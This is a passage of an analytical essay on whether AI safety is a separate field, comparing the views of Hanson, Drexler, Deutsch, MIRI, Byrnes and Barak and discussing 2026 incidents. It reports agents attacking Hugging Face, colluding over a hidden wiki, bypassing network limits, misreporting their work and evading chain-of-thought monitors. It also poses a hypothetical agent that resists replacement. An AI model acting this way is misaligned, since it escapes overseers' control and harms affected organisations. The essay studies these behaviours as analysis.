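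In another experiment, people talked to an AI, talked to a canvasser, or chatted about something neutral, and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral group, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Neither experiment tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Changing your mind about a policy does you no harm, and giving away a small bonus is hardly acting against your interest. They had already made this objection to an earlier study in which people could give up £20, pointing out that people often give to charity without any pressure. Testing the prediction would require trying to talk people into seriously harming themselves, which no ethics committee should approve.

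The results do count against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor listed persuasion among the tasks at which people are near the limit, and said that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks. In this study, slowness mattered a great deal. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as little and as slowly as a debater, its advantage disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also attribute AI's persuasiveness to the number of facts it offers, while the evidence on tailoring messages to the individual is mixed.

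The slow AI's result can support either side. The champions were as persuasive per word as the AI, which fits the idea that human skill is near its limit. But nobody who uses AI to persuade people will make it type slowly. After practising against the AI, the debaters made 54 per cent more claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

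The condition about self-interest may also protect people less than it seems to. Fraud victims usually think they are making a good investment, so a persuader who can change what people believe can also change what they believe is good for them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell which was which. But when the researchers asked people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. That drop is reassuring about elections, where voters have to stay persuaded until polling day, but less so about fraud, which may need only an hour.

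### Descendants with other values

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI might improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely and expected progress to be spread over many competing organisations. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that most fears about AI are fears people would have about any distant future. People expect AIs to be powerful and strange and to care about different things. But Hanson thinks our descendants would probably become like that even without AI, just as we have become people who would appal ancestors who took slavery for granted. He counts AIs as descendants too, because they learn from human culture and work in a human economy.

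He also thinks people can live safely alongside others who don't share their values. *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) argues that it matters more for people and robots to share laws that keep the peace than to agree about what is good. For example, a pensioner who retires abroad needs her neighbours to respect her bank account, but it doesn't much matter whether they like her religion.

Safety work then becomes a task for courts and insurers. In *Foom Liability* (2023), Hanson proposed that owners of AI systems should pay extra damages when an accident resembles the start of a takeover. He listed eight warning signs, such as the system improving itself, deceiving people or resisting its owner's control. The damages would be (M + H) × Fᴺ, where H is the harm, N is the number of warning signs that contributed to it, and M and F are set by law. If F were 2 and M negligible, the owner would pay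 eight times the harm for an accident with three of the signs. Insurers would then have a strong reason to watch for small accidents that show these signs. But damages deter only owners who survive to pay them, so the proposal depends on small accidents coming before any large one.

Hanson's comparison works only if the law would still protect people once AIs were much more powerful than humans. Laws protect pensioners partly because their neighbours want the same protection, and partly because the country would suffer if foreigners stopped trusting its banks. AIs might keep good laws among themselves and leave us out, as European settlers in America did when they respected one another's property rights but took land from the people who already lived there. Whether AIs would include us depends on what they want and what they need from us, which are the questions the comparison was meant to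 make less urgent.

Parents also have less control over their children's values than developers may have over an AI's. If people can choose what their descendants will care about, how to do so is a technical question. Hanson might reply that we shouldn't impose our values on the future, but someone could accept that moral claim and still want to know how to build an AI that obeys the law. Hanson also doesn't regard every change in values as harmless. In his more recent writing, he worries that modern culture is drifting towards habits that make a society decline, such as having very few children.

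### Services with a limited job

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI could become better than people at every task without any single AI pursuing long-term goals. Customers want particular jobs done, and a company can build a separate system for each job and give it a fixed budget, a deadline and only the information it needs. AI research also consists of such jobs, so it could be largely automated without any one system improving itself. General intelligence would then belong to the whole collection of systems, which could also develop new ones on request.

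To build a bridge, for example, people might ask one system for designs, a second to look for weaknesses and a third to estimate costs, and then choose a design. Safety work would mean designing these arrangements well. Drexler thinks agents could be dangerous, so safety still needs research, but that research is more about organising systems than giving a single mind the right values. His recent essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues that animals want to survive because evolution selected them for it, whereas developers select AI systems for doing tasks.

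The usual objection is that customers will prefer agents. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves would be more useful and learn better. Companies now sell agents that work for hours with a customer's files and programs, which seems to prove him right. Drexler can answer that these agents are still services, since the customer sets the task and the work comes to an end, and that he never said nobody would build agents. But customers pay for such an agent largely because they don't have to specify or check each step, and every step they leave to the agent makes its job less bounded.

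The Hugging Face breach is a harder case for him. The agents had a definite task and a sandbox to do it in, so this was nominally a bounded service. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* reports that hundreds of them joined the attack to find out how the test would grade them, and that OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate when they weren't supposed to. The aim of finishing the task was enough to produce this behavior, without any desire to survive.

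Drexler's plan relies on systems checking one another, so this kind of communication matters. Suppose each of two inspectors misses one dangerous plan in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one plan in ten thousand. If they have the same blind spot, or have agreed to cover for each other, both will miss one in a hundred, and the second inspector adds nothing. In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), Drexler argued that people can make collusion unlikely by using systems with different training, information and roles. A crowd of similar agents doing the same test doesn't meet those conditions, so the breach doesn't refute him. But it does show that companies may not meet them unless they have to, since running a thousand copies of one model is cheaper than training several different ones.

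His view has therefore held up fairly well as advice on how to build AI, but less well as a forecast that the services would naturally have these limits. Someone still has to work out how to keep a capable agent to its assigned task, which is a large part of what alignment researchers do.

### An AGI as a person

Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, thinks that the ability to create new explanations makes someone a person. In *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he argues that a computer could have this ability, since computers can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. But nobody knows how to write such a program, and he doesn't think that improving ordinary AI brings us closer to one. He holds that a true AGI would be a person in every morally relevant sense, and that treating it like any other program would be a kind of slavery.

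Deutsch's view changes what it means to align an AGI. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) argues that a mind that can question any idea can also question its instructions, so nobody could guarantee its obedience without destroying the creativity that makes it an AGI. Deutsch thinks people should bring it up as they bring up children, give it rights, and rely on a free society to criticise and correct its mistakes. He expects that some AGIs would do terrible things, as some people do, and that the police would deal with them. He doesn't expect AGIs to hopelessly outclass us, because people could use the same faster hardware to improve their own thinking.

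Existing institutions depend on facts about human beings that may not be true of AGIs. Children are born with an evolved need for affection and company, which parents constantly rely on in raising them, and it isn't clear what an AGI's teachers would use. A criminal can be in only one place at a time, and giving each person one vote works because people can't copy themselves to get more votes. A free society could change its rules to deal with copying, but it would first have to work out which rules are fair to persons who can be copied, which no human society has had to do.

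Being able to understand everything also doesn't determine what someone wants. Deutsch believes there are moral truths that people can discover by argument, as they discover truths about nature. Even if he is correct, a brilliant person can know what is right and decide not to do it.

Deutsch's division also leaves out the most immediate danger. If today's AI agents aren't persons, he would class them as ordinary software, to which upbringing and rights don't apply. But unlike ordinary software, an agent may break into another company's systems because its assigned task looks impossible. A system could become far better than people at hacking or biology without meeting his standard for a person. His account of AGI would then be no help in controlling it, and might make people less worried than they should be.

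### An agent that asks not to be switched off

These views can't all be right, which is easiest to see by applying them to a hypothetical case. An AI agent has kept a shipping company's accounts for a year. When the company decides to replace it, the agent objects, saying that it would like to continue and offering to pay for its own electricity with what it could earn elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably regard this as a fault and tell the engineers to stop the system and repair it. Drexler would ask why anyone had built an accounting service with goals that extended beyond the end of its work. On Hanson's view, the offer might be a sensible basis for a contract. Deutsch would ask whether the agent was creating explanations or only repeating things that people say. If it was creating them, he would regard switching it off as killing someone, and he might regard repairing it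 as worse.

The company can't follow all of this advice. If it treats the agent as a tool and Deutsch's conditions are met, it has committed a serious crime against a person. If it gives property rights to what is only a badly designed service, it has given money and legal power to a malfunctioning system. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar problem for the view that AI is a normal technology. It argues that if AI becomes as capable as defenders of that view allow, people would at least have to debate whether such systems were conscious and whether to free them, and that a technology that raises those questions is hardly normal.

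Even views that seem similar differ. Narayanan and Kapoor and Drexler all want AI to remain a set of tools, but Drexler expects those tools to far exceed human ability, while Narayanan said in an interview (Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*) that the transformation would take decades. Hanson and Deutsch both accept AIs as members of society, but Hanson expects competition to make AIs' values diverge from ours, while Deutsch hopes argument will bring everyone's values closer to the truth.

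Each comparison depends on a claim about the world or about minds. The observations in the table's last column are inferences from the views, and the writers did not propose them.

| View | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor: a technology like electricity | Adoption stays slow where it matters, and people using AI can control any AI | Serious harm from systems that few people have adopted, despite well-run controls |
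| Hanson: our descendants | Change is gradual, and powerful AIs keep to laws that protect us | AIs that respect agreements with one another but not with people |
| Drexler: a collection of services | Limited systems can do the work, and they stay within their limits | Agents that routinely exceed their tasks, or inspectors that cover for them |
| Deutsch: a person | Only a creator of explanations could be dangerous in a new way, and a free society can raise one | A system that creates no explanations but can still overpower people |

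Calling AI a tool or a child doesn't establish any of the claims in the middle column. Testing those claims requires observing how AI agents behave, and so far the evidence about that comes largely from professional testers.

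## The case for a separate technical problem

The argument's seventh and last premise is that nothing technical would be left over if engineers, lawyers, regulators and politicians each took over the part of AI safety that resembles their usual work. The field would dissolve only if this premise were true. Defenders of the field say the hardest part would be left. They have to describe it precisely enough for a critic to check whether another field already deals with it.

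### Safety and Benefits

Carlsmith defines the alignment problem by two goals. "Safety" means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, and "Benefits" means "getting access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI". He thinks the core of the problem is that "going for Benefits can lead to failure on Safety". People currently have Safety without Benefits, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

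Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by escaping or by manipulating its own training. In his terms, people lose control when rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. The AIs don't have to conspire for this to happen. He points out that humans became the dominant species although no group of humans planned it or rules the world.

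The condition about intentions excludes many bad outcomes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army, and it invades another country. The general has not gone rogue if the dictator wanted the invasion, however terrible the result, but it has if it ignores his orders or refuses to give the army back. A government that willingly hands its ministries to AI has not lost control in this sense either, so most gradual disempowerment falls outside the definition. Carlsmith thinks discussions of alignment have too often confused the question of how to stop AIs from seeking power in ways nobody intended with the question of how to make sure that things go well if AIs hold power without having seized it.

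Carlsmith counts any outcome that preserves Safety as not failing. People can avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents. They can handle it by building them but using them only for limited tasks, such as mathematics, or under very tight restrictions. To solve it, they must build superintelligent agents, gain safe access to those agents' main beneficial abilities, and achieve both Safety and Benefits. They might also get the benefits from other sources, such as AIs that don't act as agents or enhanced human minds. If all else fails, he would give up the benefits, an outcome he calls "costly non-failure".

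Someone could solve the problem in this sense and still be doomed, for example if one company has a safe superintelligence but a careless rival's rogue AI is already loose. Carlsmith accepts this because he regards aligning a superintelligence and deciding what to do with it as separate tasks. He defines the technical problem very carefully, but he values a solution chiefly for its help with problems outside that definition, such as improving cooperation between governments.

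The definition describes an ability that no election or statute could supply, but it doesn't yet show that the ability is hard to get. If LeCun is right that ordinary development will provide it, the problem is real but doesn't need its own field.

### Grown, not designed

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that ordinary development will not provide it. According to MIRI, to complete long tasks in an unpredictable world, an AI has to keep returning to its target whenever something gets in the way. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans when an opponent blocks them but keeps trying to win, without any feelings or humanlike desires. Companies are trying to build the same persistence into their agents because customers want long tasks finished.

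MIRI thinks this persistence is dangerous if the goal is wrong. A person who interrupts the AI, or a programmer who tries to change its goal, is an obstacle to that goal, just as a wall would be. The off switch is also an obstacle, because the AI is less likely to reach almost any goal if it stops running.

An AI needs more than persistence to resist shutdown. The chess engine Stockfish is persistent, but it never tries to stop its owner from closing it, because it searches only through chess positions. An AI would also need to understand that people can switch it off and have some means of preventing them. Companies supply both when they sell agents that understand computers and can access files and networks.

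The next step in the argument is that a superintelligence would probably have the wrong goal. Engineers write a learning algorithm that produces a network whose workings they mostly don't understand. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the system. It considers inner alignment the more fundamental difficulty, and says developers are extremely far from having a system that would pursue the goal they gave it, even a badly worded one.

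MIRI compares training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it produced people who like sugar and fat. These tastes once led to good nutrition, but then people invented junk food. Training may likewise produce an AI that pursues something that only happened to accompany good behaviour during training. MIRI adds that if developers reject every version whose thoughts look dangerous, they may end up with one whose dangerous thoughts are harder to see.

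The analogy is suggestive but incomplete, because natural selection couldn't examine a brain, notice a mistake and try another method, whereas developers can do all of this to some extent. MIRI replies that many of the problems of superintelligence won't appear in weaker systems, so developers will get little practice at correcting them.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI expects that AI could in principle be built without these defects, but thinks nobody is likely to work out how in time. That is why MIRI, which is known for technical research, now recommends a political remedy.

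### Why a pleasant chatbot may be weak evidence

An obvious objection is that today's chatbots mostly seem nice. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes agrees that they do, and he finds it implausible that their niceness is just a front. But he thinks it comes from how companies train language models and may not last if the training method changes.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict human text, so by default it writes what a person would probably have written. Byrnes attributes about 99 per cent of its competence to this imitation. He guesses, as an illustration, that a model's chance of producing a difficult proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on human feedback, and 30 per cent after training on problems whose answers a computer can check. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of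 ten of improvement, or 95 per cent. This is less than 99 per cent, but it still supports his point that later training mostly selects among habits the model already has. People who write kindly usually aren't hiding a plot, so a model that imitates them usually isn't either.

Byrnes expects future AI to work more like a brain and to get its motives from rewards. If you see someone queue for ice cream, you learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives you a reason to queue only if you already like ice cream. Watching someone doesn't by itself make you want anything, which is easy to forget because most people also have social instincts that make them want to fit in. An AI without those instincts would learn about human kindness as a fact about humans, and could use that fact to manipulate them. To prevent this, someone would have to write a reward function, the code that scores the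 AI's conduct, that made kindness rewarding in itself. Byrnes works on this problem and says it is unsolved. Reward functions are also open to reward hacking, as when a game-playing program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing.

This argument depends on a forecast about machines that don't exist yet, but Byrnes has a weaker version for people who expect language models to become superintelligent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of a pretrained model's behaviour is nice and would stay nice, 3 per cent is nice but would turn treacherous given the opportunity, and 37 per cent is rude or incoherent. Training on human feedback removes the rude and incoherent part. Users then see nice behaviour all the time, up from 63 per cent, but 1 part in 21 of it is still potentially treacherous, because the raters couldn't tell that part from the rest. Byrnes thinks training a model to succeed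 at tasks by whatever means work will then increase the treacherous share.

The weaker version can be tested. If it is right, and companies rely more and more on training for success without finding better ways to do it, their models should lie and cheat more as they become more capable. Byrnes cites power users' reports that this had begun to happen with models that reason at length. He is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and they disagree about the evolution analogy and how narrow a target developers have to hit, among other things.

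### The field that Shapira says is missing

When Shapira says that real AI safety is a nonexistent field, he is complaining about the lack of a field he thinks is needed. He thinks the central problem is knowing what a superintelligence that does what we want would look like, before anyone builds one that doesn't. He says people have made very little progress on this.

Shapira dismisses most current research as psychoanalysis of immature machines. When computers ran on vacuum tubes, engineers had to understand the quirks of the hardware, and a moth could cause a fault. Nobody now predicts what a computer will do by studying the electricity in its transistors. Shapira expects AI to mature in the same way. The odd preferences that researchers find in today's models would then be no guide to later models, and we would know only that those models steer events better than people can.

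The comparison with computers leaves out the program, which people can read to predict what the machine will do without studying its transistors. If AI systems lose their quirks but nobody can read their goals, researchers will still have to infer those goals from behaviour or internal workings. A reader of Shapira's essay made the related objection that if a version of Stockfish had the overriding goal of keeping its queen, anyone watching it play would soon notice, however well it played.

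This is a reasonable defence of studying behaviour, although it works best for a machine that has no reason to hide its goals. Another reader agreed with Shapira about the neglect but thought at least a few dozen people were working directly on the main difficulty, which would still make it a very small field.

### A society with time to spare

MIRI, Byrnes and Shapira all write about a world in which companies are racing one another, so a critic can suspect that the race is the real problem. One way to test this is to imagine a just, well-governed society with competent regulators, no rivals, no hurry and nobody who wants a coup. If nobody there could build a superintelligence and know what it would do, a technical problem remains even without the political causes, whether one calls it a problem of AI safety, of engineering or of the AI transition.

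To "know what it would do", the citizens would need to know, for example, that the AI would stop when they told it to and that it wouldn't deceive them about anything important. The phrase can't mean predicting every action. People who lose to Stockfish could have predicted that it would win, even though they couldn't have predicted its moves.

The test gives sensible results for other dangers. Nuclear war would not be a danger in this society, and neither would an obedient AI that carries out a coup, since nobody would give the order. But people would still die of cancer until somebody found a cure, and bridges would still fall down until somebody learned to calculate loads.

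With present methods, the answer for superintelligence seems to be no. Good government wouldn't make a neural network easier to understand, and the society would face Krueger's problem of assurance as we do. Several critics of the field seem to accept this. Ngo still thinks some version of the alignment problem is real, and Narayanan and Kapoor want research on controlling more capable agents.

A critic could answer that a society with unlimited time would eventually find the solution, so what we lack is time. But time helps only if people use it to do the necessary research. A thousand peaceful years without biology would not have produced a vaccine. The society might also wisely decide never to build a superintelligence. In Carlsmith's terms, that would avoid the problem, but the technical question would remain unsolved.

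The bridge is also the best example for the other side, since bridges pass the test and civil engineers make them safe as part of their ordinary work. The test counts against the view that the danger is all political, but it doesn't determine whether the people who do the technical work should form a separate profession.

Applying the test to real events is harder, because every leading developer is in a hurry. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened, and that it added more monitoring during a two-week pause. If two weeks was enough to improve the monitoring, a more careful company could probably have had better monitoring beforehand, so the late discovery looks like a failure of management. The attack itself is harder to explain as a failure of management.

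### Two probabilities

A simple calculation shows how a problem can be separate even when it shares remedies with other problems. Let p be the chance that people avoid losing control of AI, and q the chance of a good outcome if they do. The chance of both is p × q, so if p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, it is 0.4.

| | p | q | p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Work that raises only p | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
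| Work that raises only q | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Work that raises p but lowers q | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

These are separate problems because somebody can make progress on one without changing the other. But the value of progress on one depends on the other. Raising p by 0.1 adds a tenth of q to the total, and raising q by 0.1 adds a tenth of p. Someone who is confident about alignment therefore has a reason to work on politics. MIRI's estimate implies a p below 0.1 if governments do nothing. With p at 0.1 and q still at 0.5, the total is only 0.05. Raising p by 0.1 would double it to 0.10, while the same increase in q would bring it only to 0.06. Much of the disagreement about whether alignment deserves priority could come from different guesses at p among people who agree on what the problems are.

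The last row of the table represents a remedy that partly solves one problem but makes the other worse. For example, a government might put one company in charge of all advanced AI so that nobody has to race. The company's engineers would have more time to make their systems safe, but its owner would find it easier to seize power. In this example, raising p to 0.9 is worthwhile only if q stays above about 0.44. Carlsmith similarly warns that some ways of stabilising the situation, such as extensive top-down control, are frightening in themselves. A researcher who reports only the change in p would call such a project a success. When Critch demands that researchers think about how people will use their work, he is asking them to consider q as well.

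The multiplication allows for p and q to be related, since q is already the chance of a good outcome given that people keep control. But it requires that nothing good can follow a loss of control. Carlsmith is unsure of this and can imagine a rogue AI with better values than a human dictator's. If the chance of a good outcome after losing control were 0.1, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 would add 0.04 to the total instead of 0.05.

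The arithmetic also can't show that specialists are needed to work on p. A host can write the chance of a good dinner party as the chance that the oven works times the chance that the guests get on if it does. But if the oven always works, she doesn't need to think about it. Whether AI developers can likewise stop thinking about p depends on how their systems behave.

### Better, but not fast enough

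In March 2026 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, published *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, whose graphs show his intuitions rather than data. He thinks more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the developer's written specification. But he says alignment is improving too slowly for the higher stakes that come with greater capability.

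Suppose a new model fails half as often per task as the last one, but customers give it four times as many tasks. The number of failures doubles even though the failure rate has fallen. If the tasks also matter more, because the model now runs a hospital's computers instead of writing its newsletter, the harm more than doubles.

Barak lists dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to deliberate attack among the problems nobody has fully solved. He denies that today's models are aligned well enough to take over research on these problems. He also doubts that one clever idea would solve them. He wants methods that use more computing power to make models more honest and monitor them better, and he expects that developing these methods will take many rounds of experiments.

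Models had not shown very significant scheming or collusion, which he considers perhaps the most important piece of good news. People could therefore use models to monitor other models, even when the work had become too much for human supervisors. He warns that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard, since they already understand a good deal about their situations.

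A sceptic could cite much of this as support. Alignment is improving along with capability, as LeCun would expect, and the remaining work sounds like ordinary engineering. Barak also says that "the worst news" is that society is not ready for AI and shows no sign of getting ready. If an alignment researcher thinks institutions are in the worst state, perhaps the effort should go there.

The sceptic can further object to MIRI and Byrnes that if nasty models confirm their theory and nice ones are also compatible with it, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. This objection is stronger against MIRI than against Byrnes, who says which models should be nice and why.

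Even on Barak's ranking, the technical problem remains. He could think that q is lower than p and still think that p is much too low, and he has chosen to work on making alignment improve faster. His good news was also provisional, and four months later hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack makes it harder to assume that models won't collude, though it doesn't show that a model asked to monitor another would cover for it.

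### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking with anyone. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

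The model was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the job is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. This is very close to MIRI's argument about persistence. An agent has to work past some obstacles to be useful, but one that never gives up may also break through restrictions meant to stop it.

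The sceptic will say this is just quality control. A car maker that postpones a launch to fix faulty brakes hasn't shown that braking is an unsolved problem. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, because few customers want an agent that misreports its work. Nor had its models been getting steadily less safe. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had described the model before this one as far more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The delay was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after holding back the earlier version.

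The sceptic is right that the tests worked and that the company acted on them. The improvement from Sol to GPT-6 Astra also counts against any simple rule that more capable models behave worse, so the trade-off Byrnes describes between competence and good behaviour can't have a constant rate. But OpenAI apparently didn't know why GPT-6.1 had got worse, since it said it would investigate, whereas a brake engineer can usually explain a fault before signing off the repair.

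It is also unclear how much OpenAI fixed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the new model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

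GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test, which is the most important finding for the comparison with brakes. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and infers that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI may be losing ground, but nobody can tell from the scores without knowing how much the model's suspicion changed its behaviour. An earlier review, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, objected more generally to drawing conclusions about alignment from scores on everyday simulated tasks.

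Unlike brakes, a whole car can behave differently when it is being inspected. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software and could remove it. OpenAI's Astra could behave differently during tests without anyone having written code to make it do so, and then there would be no such code to delete.

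Developers can imitate the road test by monitoring their agents at work, as OpenAI does. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September involving a different OpenAI model. During training, an agent meant to work offline bypassed its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI later resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access.

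A delay of two and a half hours between the alarm and the shutdown is acceptable for an agent that talks to a chatbot. With the kind of AI that MIRI and Carlsmith worry about, the developers would want to know how it behaves outside a test before releasing it. Good management can shorten the delay, and a patient society would presumably have done so already. But that society would still need a way to tell a model that behaves well from one that has recognised the test, and patient inspection won't provide it unless somebody works out what to look for.

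## AI safety as a community with its own institutions

Research on how to tell a well-behaved model from one that has recognised it is being tested needs organisations that employ people, train them and check their results. AI safety already has such organisations, even if it is loosely defined. Similarly, geographers disagree about what unites the study of glaciers with the study of shopping centres, but a student who wants to study glaciers knows which department to apply to. AI safety may likewise be a real field because a community of people treats it as one. If so, it matters what holds that community together and what would change if it gave up the name.

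### Outside the universities

Until recently, most academics kept away from alignment. Krueger says they saw it as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the institutions that alignment researchers built for themselves instead. Beginners train on programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors. Applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold in three years. Researchers publish on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Even people who work in alignment have to win the trust of existing members before they can join the forum.

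Much of the money for AI safety comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, because American government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment. The best-known donor, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". It is also the main funder of Transformer, so the publication is part of the circle it was criticising.

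AI safety researchers had practical reasons to avoid academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he thinks is like three years in other subjects. Peer review in computer science is also poor, partly because overworked reviewers pass the job to ChatGPT. But when Krueger asked people in 2023 why they didn't publish in the usual places, he heard weaker reasons. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and some said they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper.

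### Seventeen experts

People who share a funder don't necessarily share beliefs. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study from the research non-profit FAR.AI, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how human-level AI would arrive, how it might cause a catastrophe and what the community had got wrong.

Seven of the experts accepted, at least to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some were more worried about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or gradual disempowerment. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a language model with improvements, while four expected something quite different. They had no common view of the community's mistakes. Some said it relied too much on theory or was too insular, and others said it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading companies.

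The interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone, so the eight people who appear on neither side of the takeover question may hold any view on it. Nobody from MIRI took part, although many participants criticised it, and everyone in the sample already took existential risk from AI fairly seriously. The study is still good evidence that even people who shared that concern had no agreed theory of how the disaster would happen.

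People in the community also don't share a method. Nguyen and Barnett (2026) observe in *psa almost nobody is working on alignment* that much of the community does indirect work, such as policy, demonstrations of danger, tests of what models can do, and control (keeping an AI from doing harm even if it is misaligned). They don't call this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* shows a similar range at Google DeepMind, where the safety teams' work runs from studying the inside of models to banning users' accounts.

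Cancer research is just as mixed. It employs surgeons, geneticists and statisticians who couldn't do one another's jobs but who all work on the same disease. The comparison supports the view that AI safety is a field. But if Nguyen and Barnett are right, it also gives donors a reason to worry, because if hardly any of a cancer charity's scientists were looking for a treatment, the charity would have to explain why.

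### Whether today's models are evidence about tomorrow's

Most technical researchers study existing models, and some people in the community doubt that anyone can learn much about AGI this way. If they are right, much of the field's work is careful study of products that will soon be obsolete.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* defends something close to that view. It points out that nobody would study the hand-written opponents in a shooting game from around 2000 to learn how a language model works, although people called both AI. Assuming that a language model resembles an AGI is therefore a strong claim about how intelligence works, and people often make it without noticing. In the FAR.AI interviews, Daniel Filan made the related point that, not long before, many people had expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human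 Go players, because that was the exciting result of the time.

Boaz Barak makes the opposite assumption in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He expects AGI to be, to a large extent, a scaled-up version of current models, so researchers can develop safety techniques on the models they have. He doubts a technique will work on later models if it shows no sign of working on current ones. On his view, a theorist who waits for AGI before testing an idea is probably wasting time.

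The evidence so far favours Barak, since the leading models of 2026 still descend from the language models of 2023. That doesn't settle what a superintelligence will be like, and Byrnes expects it to learn in a different way. But two of FAR.AI's interviewees said language models are worth studying even if AGI will probably be something else, because nobody can study a machine that doesn't exist. It can make sense to guard against an immediate danger even when a later one is more likely to be fatal.

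Work on current models can also be worth doing for its own sake, just as a vaccine against this winter's flu saves lives even if the strain is gone by next year. If agents break into other companies' systems in 2026, a way to stop them is a real result, even if it doesn't apply to later agents.

### The quarrel with AI ethics

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from other researchers who work on the harms of AI. They objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored the damage companies were already doing.

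*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that such exchanges encourage a false belief in two opposed camps. In the caricature, the ethics camp cares about discrimination, blames society and thinks AI is overhyped, while the alignment camp cares about extinction, wants a technical solution and believes the hype. According to the paper, both groups think that technology companies usually don't take ethics seriously, both want regulation, and they support many of the same policies. Many people also fit neither description.

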